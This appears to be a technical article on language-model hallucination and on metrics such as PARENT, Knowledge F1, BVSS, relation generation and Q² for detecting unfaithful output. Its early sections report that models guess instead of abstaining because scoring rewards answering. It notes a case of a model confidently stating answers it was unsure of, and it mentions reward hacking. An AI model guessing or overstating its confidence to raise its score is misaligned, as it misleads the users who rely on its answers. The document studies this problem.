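A model's accuracy and hallucination rate can rise together. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when unsure, it gets 40 right and none wrong, but if it guesses, it gets about 52 right and 48 wrong.

The hallucination rate in the last row doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the other would have a rate of 100%. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis, reports a rate of this kind along with accuracy and an index that balances the two.

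### Results from 2026

Models recall more facts than they did a year ago, but they do not always abstain more often. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience in April, a record at the time. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, so it answered a little under 39% of all questions incorrectly.

Claude Fable 5 showed a similar pattern in June. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and first on the combined index, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not have the right one.

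*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly in April on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4.6 answered about 46% correctly. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more right and more wrong answers. After subtracting errors, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.

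The September questions were "closed-book", meaning the models could not search the web. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified test recall, so their results presumably exclude search too. Search made a large difference in the *HALLUHARD* conversations, but it does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model may find nothing useful and still gain by answering.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

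Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that changing how models are scored cannot eliminate hallucination. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of words and has no representation of what it knows. A low probability shows only that a continuation is unusual, so the model cannot use it to detect its own ignorance. "I don't know" is then one more learned phrase, and rewarding it cannot teach a model when to use it. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination. In their own experiments, a "Licensing Oracle" prevented every false answer by checking the model's claims against a structured store of facts and blocking those that failed.

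Those experiments show that an external check works when the store covers the question. Other methods may also work, since the SimpleQA results suggest that a model's abstentions can reflect what it knows. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen from 24% to about 12%. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and still answered 22% of all questions correctly. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but random refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

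In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If that description is right, the model had information about its own uncertainty that its answers did not convey. Ackermann and Emanuilov hold that a transformer can't have such information.

OpenAI disputes claims that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This proves that a system can avoid hallucination, but few people would want one so limited. Their theorem also implies that a model that never errs must be poorly calibrated to its training text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that some hallucination is unavoidable and that the way models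 are scored adds to it.

A harder objection is that the arithmetic proves only that guessing maximizes a right-or-wrong score, not that this scoring made current models guess. Developers do, however, use benchmark results to choose between versions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, without separating them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but honest responses to the two would differ.

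The theory also fits short answers better than long ones. It counts a biography with one false date as an error, just like one that is false throughout. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for such text, and that a model can express uncertainty without saying "I don't know", for example by leaving out a detail or answering "sometime in autumn" when asked for a birthday.

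## Word-overlap metrics and PARENT

BLEU and ROUGE are only as reliable as the reference they compare an output with. When the reference diverges from the source table, an output with an invented detail can score higher than one that reports the table correctly.

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, illustrate the problem with a Wikipedia table about the drummer Michael Dahlquist. It lists his birth, death and occupation. The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table does not mention. They made up three outputs that begin with the same name, dates and occupation but end differently:

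| Ending of the output | Supported by the table? | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | No | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Nothing added | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the output with the invented band first, because "in the" and "band" also appear in the reference. ROUGE ranks the most informative correct output last. Dhingra and colleagues proposed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table), which compares each output with the table as well as the reference and ranks the three outputs correctly.

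### Building the metric

An invented example is small enough to work through by hand:

- **Table:** name Ada Cole, born 1950, occupation drummer
- **Reference:** "Ada Cole was a drummer in Silkworm"
- **Candidate A:** "Ada Cole was a drummer born 1950"
- **Candidate B:** "Ada Cole was a drummer in Texas"

Everything in A is correct, while "Texas" in B is made up. But B has higher plain word precision, because six of its seven words appear in the reference, compared with five of A's seven.

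PARENT starts by estimating $w(g)$, the probability that the table supports an n-gram $g$. Dhingra and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The *word-overlap* version takes the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table, whether in a value or in the name of an attribute:

$$w(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(g_j \in \bar{T})$$

Here $g_j$ is the $j$-th word of the n-gram and $\bar{T}$ is the set of words in the table. "Born" and "1950" each get a value of 1, "Texas" gets 0, and the bigram "drummer in" gets 0.5.

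The *co-occurrence* version can also recognize related words. It uses a training set of tables and references to estimate $\Pr(g_j \Leftarrow v)$, the probability that a table word $v$ supports a text word $g_j$. For each word in the text it takes the table word that supports it best, and it then takes the geometric mean over the n-gram:

$$w(g) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} \max_{v \in \bar{T}} \Pr(g_j \Leftarrow v)\Big)^{1/n}$$

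If texts about people listed as "drummer" often contain the word "drums", then "drums" gets some credit in a text about Ada Cole, even though her table does not contain the word.

The next step is *entailed precision*, the share of the output that either the reference or the table supports. Let $\#_G(g)$ be the number of times $g$ occurs in the output $G$, and $\#_{G,R}(g)$ the smaller of its counts in the output and the reference $R$. For n-grams of length $n$,

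$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G_n} \big[\#_{G,R}(g) + \big(\#_G(g) - \#_{G,R}(g)\big)\,w(g)\big]}{\sum_{g \in G_n} \#_G(g)}$$

An n-gram that matches the reference gets full credit, and any other n-gram gets $w(g)$. In candidate A, five words match the reference and the table supports the other two, so entailed precision is 1. In candidate B, neither the reference nor the table supports "Texas", so entailed precision is 6/7.

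Recall has two parts. The part that uses the reference measures how much of it the output covers, but weights each n-gram by $w(g)$, so that a system loses little for omitting something the table does not contain:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_{G,R}(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R_n} \#_R(g)\,w(g)}$$

Of the reference's seven words, only "Ada", "Cole" and "drummer" are in the table, and both candidates contain all three. Both candidates therefore have a recall of 1 against the reference, and neither is penalized for leaving out Silkworm.

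The part that uses the table measures how much of each of its $K$ values the output contains:

$$E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{LCS}(\bar{r}_k, G)}{|\bar{r}_k|}$$

Here $\bar{r}_k$ is the text of the $k$-th value, $|\bar{r}_k|$ is its length in words, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the value and the output, as in ROUGE-L. Candidate A includes all three values and scores 1. Candidate B leaves out the year of birth and scores 2/3.

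A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two parts:

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{1-\lambda}\, E_r(T)^{\lambda}$$

Researchers with human ratings can choose the $\lambda$ that makes the metric agree best with those ratings. Without ratings, they can set $1-\lambda$ to the reference's own recall against the table, which gives each example its own weight. A reference that covers most of the table is a good guide to what the output should contain, so it gets more weight. Ada Cole's reference covers two of the three values, so $1-\lambda = 2/3$ and $\lambda = 1/3$. On WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, this rule gives an average $\lambda$ of 0.6.

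PARENT is the harmonic mean of entailed precision and combined recall:

$$\text{PARENT} = \frac{2\,E_p\,E_r}{E_p + E_r}$$

| Single-word version | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | 5/7 | 6/7 |
| Entailed precision | 1 | 6/7 |
| Recall against the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Recall against the table | 1 | 2/3 |
| Combined recall, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 1 | 0.87 |
| F-score | 1 | 0.87 |

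If a table has several references, PARENT calculates the F-score with each one and keeps the highest. A system's score is the average over all its outputs.

### Why it uses runs of up to four words

The full metric calculates precision and reference recall for runs of one, two, three and four words and takes the geometric mean of the four values, as BLEU does. If it used only single words, a system could score well by listing the contents of the table. "Ada Cole 1950 drummer" would get a perfect F-score of 1 in the single-word version. But it shares no run of three or four words with the reference, and its score in the full metric is 0.04.

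A geometric mean is zero if any of its components is zero, so Dhingra and colleagues replace zeros with 0.00001. Even so, an output that shares no four-word run with the reference can have a reference recall of at most 0.056, however well it matches otherwise. With WikiBio's average weight, that limits combined recall to about 0.32.

With the word-overlap version of $w(g)$, candidate A scores 0.89 and candidate B scores 0.83 on the full metric. The gap is smaller than in the single-word version because A matches fewer of the reference's longer word sequences. BLEU scores A at 0.61 and B at 0.81.

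### Tests against human judgments

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues generated biographies from WikiBio tables with 16 models: a template, two simple neural networks and 13 versions of a stronger network that can copy words from its input. The 13 versions used different settings for choosing the output text. About 500 crowd workers made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of biographies, eight for each of 1,100 tables. They chose the better biography based on how natural it sounded, whether the table supported everything in it and whether it included the most important information.

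The researchers converted these choices into one human score per model and calculated the Pearson correlation with each metric. They did this once for four models of different types and once for the 13 versions of the strongest network:

| Metric | Different types of model | Versions of one model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with the table as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
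| PARENT, co-occurrence | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| PARENT, word overlap | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Because ROUGE's correlation was negative, a developer who used it to choose settings would tend to pick the worse ones. Adding the table's words to the references, as the table-aware version of BLEU does, brings only part of PARENT's improvement. PARENT's closest rival, with an average correlation of 0.758, was the F-score version of relation generation, which extracts facts from the output and compares them with the table.

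PARENT's high correlation depends heavily on two parts of the formula. When the researchers removed $w(g)$, so that only the reference could support an n-gram and every part of the reference counted equally, the average correlation fell from 0.838 to 0.168. When they set $\lambda$ to 0, which removes recall against the table, it fell to 0.328. Both figures are below BLEU's, so PARENT needs the table both to allow for differences from the reference and to reward coverage.

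Tuning $\lambda$ to the human ratings raised the average to 0.913, but the researchers tested it on the same ratings, so that figure is probably optimistic. The correlations for different types of model are also less reliable than they look, because each one compares only four models. The researchers resampled the tables 500 times, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tables, but not how much it depends on the choice of models.

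They also varied how many of the references diverged from their tables. PARENT's correlation with human judgments stayed high throughout, while BLEU's changed a lot. Surprisingly, among versions of one model, BLEU did worst when every reference was faithful to its table. These references tended to leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalized versions that reported more of it, but the human judges did not. Removing unsupported facts from the references would not have fixed this.

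PARENT had a smaller advantage when people wrote the references from the data. Dhingra and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of nine systems on 223 inputs from the WebNLG challenge. The co-occurrence version of PARENT correlated at 0.877 with ratings of meaning, compared with 0.775 for BLEU and 0.860 for CIDEr, another overlap metric. BLEU correlated slightly better with ratings of grammar and fluency. Averaged over all three ratings, the correlation was 0.846 for PARENT and 0.815 for BLEU.

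The co-occurrence version did better on WebNLG and the word-overlap version on WikiBio. Dhingra and colleagues point out that WebNLG texts paraphrase the data more, and word overlap cannot detect paraphrases. The quality of the training pairs may also matter, because co-occurrence counts from WikiBio come largely from divergent references. A table word could therefore count as support for details that biographers merely tend to mention along with it.

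None of these correlations shows that PARENT can judge a single text. In a test on pairs of texts, the co-occurrence version scored the human judge's choice higher in 60.6% of pairs, the word-overlap version in 59.8%, and BLEU in 55.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Only one worker judged each pair, so some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent human choices, and the texts often differed only slightly. Even so, a metric that agrees with the judge about 60% of the time is of little use for deciding whether to publish a particular biography.

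### Errors that the formula misses

The workers judged style and coverage as well as faithfulness, so the high correlations do not measure how well PARENT detects hallucinations. Ji and colleagues describe PARENT as a general metric, like BLEU and ROUGE. Its F-score reflects both hallucination and omission, so a low score does not show which occurred. Some researchers therefore also report precision and recall, as in *Sketch and Refine* (2021), a paper on generating text from tables.

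The word-overlap version of entailed precision checks whether a word is in the table, not whether the output uses it correctly. Suppose the table says that the Rockets scored 108 points and the Nuggets 96, and the reference names the winner but not the score. An output that says "The Rockets scored 96 points and the Nuggets scored 108" gets the same PARENT score as the true version. Both numbers are in the table, so swapping them changes neither $w(g)$ nor the recall.

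If the reference gives the correct scores in the same words, the swap does lower the score. Entailed precision is still 0.87, because the false runs are made of words from the table, but recall against the reference drops to 0.49. Recall drops because the word order changed, so a true sentence that words the result differently also loses most of the long runs.

PARENT can score a wrong number higher than the right one when the right one has to be calculated from the table. The Rockets won by 12 points, but 12 is not in the table, so a sentence that gives the correct margin gets no credit for it unless the reference mentions it. A sentence that gives the margin as 13 does get credit, because the table lists 13 losses for Denver.

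Paraphrase and negation cause similar problems. In the single-word version with word overlap, "Ada Cole was not a drummer" scores 0.85, since "not" is its only unsupported word. "Ada Cole played drums" is true but scores 0.51, because neither "played" nor "drums" appears in the table or the reference. The co-occurrence version might count "drums" as supported, but it also scores short runs of words separately and doesn't account for how "not" changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their simple versions of $w(g)$ do not handle paraphrase or complex inference, and suggest using word vectors or a stronger entailment model when a task requires them.

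PARENT also gives full credit for anything that matches the reference, even if the table does not support it. Dhingra and colleagues considered this safe because a system was very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" unless the table contained it. That was reasonable for the small networks of 2019, but a large language model may well have been trained on the Wikipedia article that the reference came from. If a model produced "Ada Cole was a drummer in Silkworm", the full metric would give it 0.93, more than the 0.89 it gives candidate A, which states only what the table supports.

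### Using only the table: PARENT-T

*Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses PARENT-T, which leaves the reference out of the calculation so that unsupported content gets no credit for also appearing in the reference. Its precision is roughly the share of the output's words that occur in the table, and its recall is the share of the table's words that occur in the output. According to the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), PARENT-T uses the word-overlap version of $w(g)$.

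Wang and colleagues tested five systems on WikiPerson, a collection of longer biographies with several sentences per table. The two metrics produced very different precision and recall for the same texts:

| System | PARENT precision | PARENT-T precision | PARENT recall | PARENT-T recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their new model | 62.86 | 43.52 | 48.83 | 85.21 |
| Earlier WikiPerson model | 63.92 | 41.10 | 44.83 | 84.34 |
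| Simple neural network | 49.09 | 33.13 | 41.80 | 76.07 |

PARENT-T's precision is low largely because tables seldom contain words such as "was" and "the", and there is no reference to supply them. A precision of 43.52 therefore does not mean that more than half of the text was hallucinated. The score is useful only for comparing systems, and even then a change in style can affect it. The model with the highest precision also differs between the two metrics, although both put all five systems in the same order by overall F-score.

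Without the reference, PARENT also no longer penalizes outputs that merely list the table's values. "Ada Cole 1950 drummer" contains every value and nothing else, so it would get a perfect PARENT-T score. Wang and colleagues also used BLEU and other reference-based metrics, which would penalize such an output.

### Using only the relevant cells: ToTTo

Recall against the whole table makes no sense if the output should describe only a small part of it. ToTTo's annotators highlighted a few cells in each table, so Parikh and colleagues changed PARENT to compute table recall on only those cells. Precision and reference recall still use the full table, so a system can mention other cells without a penalty, but doing so doesn't improve its table recall.

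Their results show that the modified metric reveals little about faithfulness when two systems write similar text. On tables whose combination of headers had not appeared in training, the two BERT-based models scored 46.7 and 46.8 on PARENT, but human judges rated 74.2% of the first model's outputs faithful and only 66.6% of the second's. BLEU did no better, with 34.8 for the first model and 35.1 for the second. A single wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence and barely affect either score.

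### Knowledge F1 and the reward for copying

In dialogue, the human reply is an even less reliable reference than a biography, because people can answer the same remark in many ways. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff et al., 2021) instead compares the model's reply with the passage that the human speaker used when writing the original reply. Its metric, *Knowledge F1*, is the word-level F1 between the two.

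They tested it on Wizard of Wikipedia with BART, a pretrained language model. In one version, BART received only the conversation. In another, a search component supplied five passages from Wikipedia, and in a third, BART received the exact text that the human had used. They also scored the human reply and an unaltered copy of the knowledge text:

| Reply | F1 with the human reply | Knowledge F1 |
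|---|---|---|
| Human reply | 100 | 35.9 |
| Copy of the knowledge text | 35.9 | 100 |
| BART, conversation only | 21.0 | 17.7 |
| BART with retrieved passages | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| BART with the human's knowledge text | 39.1 | 61.2 |

Ordinary F1 barely changes when BART gets retrieved passages, while Knowledge F1 rises by almost half. That rise agrees with a separate test of 100 replies about new topics, in which human judges found factual errors in 68.2% of replies from BART without retrieval and in 8% to 22% of replies from most versions with retrieval.

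Knowledge F1 also detected a problem that ordinary F1 missed. When the researchers retrieved 25 passages instead of five, F1 improved but Knowledge F1 fell. Human judges also found more hallucination, which rose from 7.9% to 19.8% of replies for one model and from 17.0% to 21.5% for another. With so few replies, the smaller increase could be due to chance, but both increases are consistent with the fall in Knowledge F1.

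The metric's main weakness is that it rewards copying. A reply that repeats the passage and ignores the conversation gets a perfect score. Human replies score far lower, partly because people add unsupported remarks, but also because they shorten and paraphrase the passage, which lowers the score even when every fact is right. On CMU_DoG, the collection of conversations about films, human replies score 5.21. BART scores 6.6 there without seeing any passage, though its replies are very unlikely to follow the passage more closely than those of people who were reading it.

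Like PARENT, Knowledge F1 is insensitive to a single wrong word. If the passage is "Thierry Henry was born in 1977" and the reply gives the year as 1931, as BART's did in one of the examples, five of the six words still match and the score is 0.83. A correct reply that draws on another passage would score much lower.

Common words can also inflate the score, since almost any two English sentences share a few. To reduce this, Shuster and colleagues proposed *Rare F1*, which ignores frequent words. It compares the generated reply with the human reply, so it works on datasets that do not record which passage the speaker used. However, it depends on the human reply being a good reference.

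### Comparing meanings in translation

In translation, extra facts in the references are less of a problem than good translations that use different words. *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) aims to find translations that read well but have the wrong meaning. In one example, a system translated a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young into a fluent English sentence about not having to go to bed. A low BLEU score cannot reliably identify such cases, because a correct translation with different vocabulary also gets a low score.

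Their *bag-of-vectors sentence similarity* (BVSS) compares word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. It groups a sentence's words into clusters of similar meaning and uses the number of clusters, $I$, as a measure of how much information the sentence contains. It then pools the words of the system's translation $S$ and the reference $R$ and clusters them again:

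$$\text{BVSS}(S,R) = \frac{I(S) + I(R) - I(S \cup R)}{I(S \cup R)}$$

The numerator is the amount of information the two sentences share. Suppose the reference has the content words "parents teach children" and the translation has "mothers teach kids skills". If the vectors group "parents" with "mothers" and "children" with "kids", the reference has three clusters, the translation has four, and the pooled words also have four. The sentences share $4 + 3 - 4 = 3$ clusters, and BVSS is 3/4, while word overlap would match only "teach".

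Dividing the shared information by $I(R)$ instead gives the proportion of the reference that the translation preserves, which is low when the translation omits something. Dividing by $I(S)$ gives the proportion of the translation that the reference supports, which is low when the translation adds something. In the example, the two proportions are 3/3 and 3/4, which correctly indicates that the translation omits nothing and adds "skills".

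Martindale and colleagues compared BVSS with human ratings of how well individual translations from six languages into English preserved the meaning. BVSS correlated with the ratings at 0.543, compared with 0.462 for BLEU and 0.296 for a simpler method that averages a sentence's word vectors. The metric was weakest at finding hallucinated content, since the version that measures additions reached only 0.469, barely better than BLEU, while the version that measures omissions reached 0.536.

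Its results were much better for separating real translations from unrelated sentences, with an F1 of 99.2%, but this test was easy because the researchers made the bad examples by pairing reference translations at random. They then looked for fluent but inadequate translations in the output of 36 systems, flagging a sentence only if both BLEU and BVSS were low and a separate measure rated it fluent. They flagged fewer than 2% of sentences for every system. The true rates are probably lower, since the fluency measure accepted many clumsy sentences.

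BVSS needs a reference translation, so developers can use it to test a system, but it can't be used to warn users about errors in a new translation. It also ignores word order, so a sentence that reverses who did what to whom has the same clusters as the correct one. It is also likely to be weak on names. Cities tend to appear in similar contexts, so the vectors for Oslo and Stockholm may be close together, and BVSS may miss a mistranslation that would mislead a traveller.

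### Use in 2025 and 2026

Word-overlap metrics remain common despite many predictions that they would be replaced. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and BLEU and ROUGE remained among the main ones. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of translation papers. Papers usually reported newer metrics alongside these scores. The share of papers that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

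PARENT applies to fewer tasks because it needs both structured data and a reference. New benchmarks often lack references. *FreshTab* (2025), which collects recent tables so that models cannot have seen them in training, relies mainly on TAPEX, a neural network trained to decide whether a table supports a statement. It also uses a language model as a judge and has people mark errors in a sample.

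Researchers still calculate PARENT on older benchmarks. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, October 2026) used it as one of eight reference-based metrics to evaluate generated descriptions of knowledge graphs. The study compared T5-large, an older model fine-tuned on each dataset, with newer models given a prompt and a few examples. In one set of results, T5-large had a PARENT score of 0.693 and GPT-5 mini 0.649. But when two language models judged the outputs against the graph, the prompted models had fewer contradictions and omissions.

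The way PARENT sets $\lambda$ may explain part of this difference. Dhingra and colleagues found that WebNLG references often cover all the data, in which case $\lambda$ is 0 and recall depends only on the reference. Two of the three datasets in the 2026 comparison are versions of WebNLG, and the third includes data from it. A model fine-tuned on such references learns their typical wording, so it will match more of their four-word sequences than a model that phrases the same facts differently.

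The judges' scores are also imperfect. Priyanka and colleagues had people label 220 outputs and found that the judges missed unsupported elaboration, the type of error typical of the prompted models. Fine-tuned and prompted systems had faithfulness problems in a similar share of outputs according to the human labels, but the fine-tuned ones mostly corrupted or omitted facts. PARENT penalizes an elaboration if its words are in neither the graph nor the reference, but it penalizes a correct paraphrase in the same way, so a gap of 0.044 between two models could come from either.

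## Metrics that extract facts or ask questions

PARENT can give a report with swapped scores the same credit as a correct one, because it checks which words are in the table and not how they connect. Fact extraction checks the connections by converting each statement in the output into a record like those in the table and looking for a match. For example, "The Rockets scored 96 points" becomes (Rockets, points, 96). The table contains all three parts but not the combination, so the statement counts as an error.

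### Slot error rate

Extraction is easiest when the texts are short and the attributes come from a fixed list. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) used an early form of slot error rate to choose between candidate sentences. The system wrote placeholders for names and prices, so a program could count missing and redundant ones by exact matching. This did not work for yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a hotel allows dogs, because they have no value to replace with a placeholder.

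For E2E, Dušek and colleagues searched finished texts for patterns instead, and divided the number of added, missing and wrong slots by the number of slots in the input. The input for the coffee shop Cotto has seven slots: name, type, food, price range, rating, area and a nearby pub. The crowd worker who moved Cotto from the riverside to the city centre also left out the price range. With one wrong slot and one missing slot, the error rate is 2/7, or 0.29. The formula in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) also counts repetitions. *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) notes that this kind of rate can exceed 1, because a text can contain more errors than its input has slots.

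The pattern-matching script worked better on machine output than on human writing. Its own slot error rate was 4.2% on the crowd workers' texts, but a manual check of 400 system outputs found only two mistakes. Neural systems tend to use common phrasings, which the patterns cover. But a script of this kind can't detect anything it has no pattern for, so if an otherwise accurate text added that Cotto has live music, the script would still give it an error rate of zero.

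### Relation generation, content selection and content ordering

Basketball reports need a more flexible extractor. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced the RotoWire dataset, which has 628 records per game. The paper's extractor pairs each player, team or city in a sentence with each number in the same sentence. A neural network then predicts what the number measures, or that the two are unrelated. The network is trained on human-written reports and their tables, without hand-labelled examples. If a player had five assists and five rebounds, either label counts as correct for "five" during training.

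They defined three metrics from the extracted records:

- **Relation generation** is the share of the output's records that appear in the table, reported with the number of correct records.
- **Content selection** is the precision and recall of the output's records against those extracted from the reference.
- **Content ordering** compares the order of the two lists. It counts the edits needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1.

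Suppose the reference is "Houston (18–5) beat Denver (10–13) 108–96" and the output is "Houston (18–4) beat Denver 108–96". The reference gives six records and the output gives four, one of them false:

| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relation generation | 3 of the output's 4 records are in the table | 75% |
| Content selection, precision | 3 of the output's 4 records are in the reference | 75% |
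| Content selection, recall | 3 of the reference's 6 records are in the output | 50% |
| Content ordering | 1 replacement and 2 deletions, so 1 − 3/6 | 50% |

Only relation generation measures faithfulness to the table. An output with other true facts than the reference's would do badly on the remaining scores.

Extraction errors can raise or lower the score. If the extractor misses Houston's four losses, relation generation rises to 3/3, or 100%, and the hallucination goes uncounted. If it assigns Denver's 96 points to Houston, the score falls to 2/4, and a correct statement counts as a hallucination.

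Wiseman and colleagues' extractor was over 90% accurate on new data but found only about 60% of the relations the tables supported. Even the professional journalists' reports scored 91.8% on relation generation. A simple template scored 99.4%, probably in part because its fixed sentences are easy to parse. The best neural system scored 71.1%, although its BLEU score was more than twice the template's (14.46 to 6.87).

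To check the metric, Wiseman and colleagues had people count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from four neural systems. The systems' relation generation scores were 48%, 58%, 61% and 69%, and the shares of facts that raters counted as supported were 42%, 56%, 68% and 67%, so the two methods broadly agree. There is less evidence for content ordering, because people's ratings of how natural the order was did not differ significantly between systems.

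Agreement on rates does not mean that the metric finds most errors. Thomson and Reiter proposed a stricter test that uses their hand-marked basketball summaries to show which individual mistakes a metric finds. Wiseman and colleagues' extractor looks mostly for names paired with numbers, so it produces no record for some mistakes. *Generation Challenges* (2021), which gives the results of a competition to detect such errors, includes a generated report that credits Memphis with a "strong" first half when the team had played badly, but no cell in the table contains "strong" or "weak".

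### Why a poor extractor can rank systems well

WikiBio's biographies have no fixed set of attributes, so Dhingra and colleagues trained a network to generate a whole table from a text. The network's F-score was only 35.1%. Part of the shortfall was probably unavoidable, because the biographies leave out much of what their tables contain.

They then used the extractor to score the 16 systems from their PARENT experiments. The F-score between the extracted records and the table correlated with human judgments at 0.753 for different types of model and 0.763 for versions of one model. Averaging over many texts can rank systems correctly even when individual decisions are unreliable. If the extractor produces a matching record for 40% of true statements and 5% of false ones, a system that is 90% accurate scores about 0.37 and one that is 70% accurate scores about 0.30. Both scores are far too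 low, but they rank the systems correctly. The ranking can go wrong if the extractor works better on one system's style than another's, as may have happened with the basketball template.

Averaging can't reduce a metric's errors when it judges a single text. For pairs of biographies, the extraction metric agreed with the human choice 58.8% of the time, slightly less often than PARENT. Content selection also failed to rank similar systems correctly, because it depends on the divergent references. Its correlation was 0.735 for different types of model but −0.604 for versions of one model.

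### Q²: questions about a reply

An extractor needs to know in advance what kinds of fact to look for, which is impractical in open conversation. A question can be about anything. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, adapted a method from summarization to test whether a reply and its background passage give the same answers:

1. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the reply. Each is a potential answer.
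2. A language model writes up to five questions for each phrase. A second model answers them from the reply, and Q² keeps the best question that leads back to exactly the marked phrase. It drops questions about "I" or "you" and those containing "my" or "your", because opinions need no support.
3. The second model answers the remaining questions from the passage, or reports that the passage has no answer.
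4. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. For any other pair, an entailment model judges whether the passage's answer implies the reply's. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0. If the model finds neither, the score is the word-level F1 between the answers.
5. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

The entailment step is for answers that mean the same but share no words. If the reply says the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed in "LA" and the passage says "Los Angeles", word overlap is zero, but one answer implies the other.

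Three of Honovich and colleagues' examples show the method succeeding twice and failing once:

| Stage | Coffee | Pandas | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Coffee is very acidic | Pandas rely on vulnerable species | Purple is my favourite colour, and it's between red and blue |
| Passage | Coffee is slightly acidic | Pandas are a vulnerable species that relies on conservation | Purple is between blue and red |
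| Marked phrase | "coffee" | "vulnerable species" | "my favorite color" |
| Question | What is very acidic? | What are they reliant on? | What is purple? |
| Answer from the passage | None | "conservation" | A different description |
| Result | 0, correctly | 0, correctly | A mismatch, although the reply is faithful |

The filter for opinions misses the third case because "my" is in the answer, not the question. The reply had only two valid questions, so if the entailment model treats the mismatch as a contradiction, the reply scores only 0.5 even with a perfect score on the other question. A reply with that score counts as inconsistent under Honovich and colleagues' threshold.

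If the passage can't answer a question generated from a reply, that is good evidence of a hallucination but not proof. In tests of two dialogue systems, the passage had no answer to 55% and 62% of the questions from inconsistent replies, compared with 15% and 10% of those from consistent replies. Each unanswerable question from a consistent reply wrongly lowers that reply's score.

Q² produced no valid question for about 20% of randomly chosen replies, often because they were small talk or contained a pronoun that referred to an earlier turn. In these cases, Q² applies the entailment model to the whole reply and passage.

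On 600 labelled replies, half of them inconsistent, Q² was 77.3% accurate. Accuracy was 73.1% without the entailment step and 65.3% with the entailment model alone. Q² flagged 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but also 32.1% of the consistent ones, which is too many for a chatbot that blocks every flagged reply.

Q²'s system-level correlation was much higher, at 0.98, but Honovich and colleagues simulated the systems by mixing labelled replies so that between 5% and 25% were inconsistent. Real systems also differ in style and length. Even word overlap with the passage reached 0.88 on this test. On 260 replies from TopicalChat, Q² correlated at 0.46 with ratings of whether a reply used its background knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the best earlier metric. Those ratings measure use of the knowledge more than accuracy.

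### Data-QuestEval: questions about a table

Q² generates questions only about what the reply contains, so it cannot detect omissions. QuestEval, a summarization metric, also generates questions about the source and answers them from the output. To apply it to tables, *Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) needed models that could generate and answer questions about structured data, but few suitable training sets existed.

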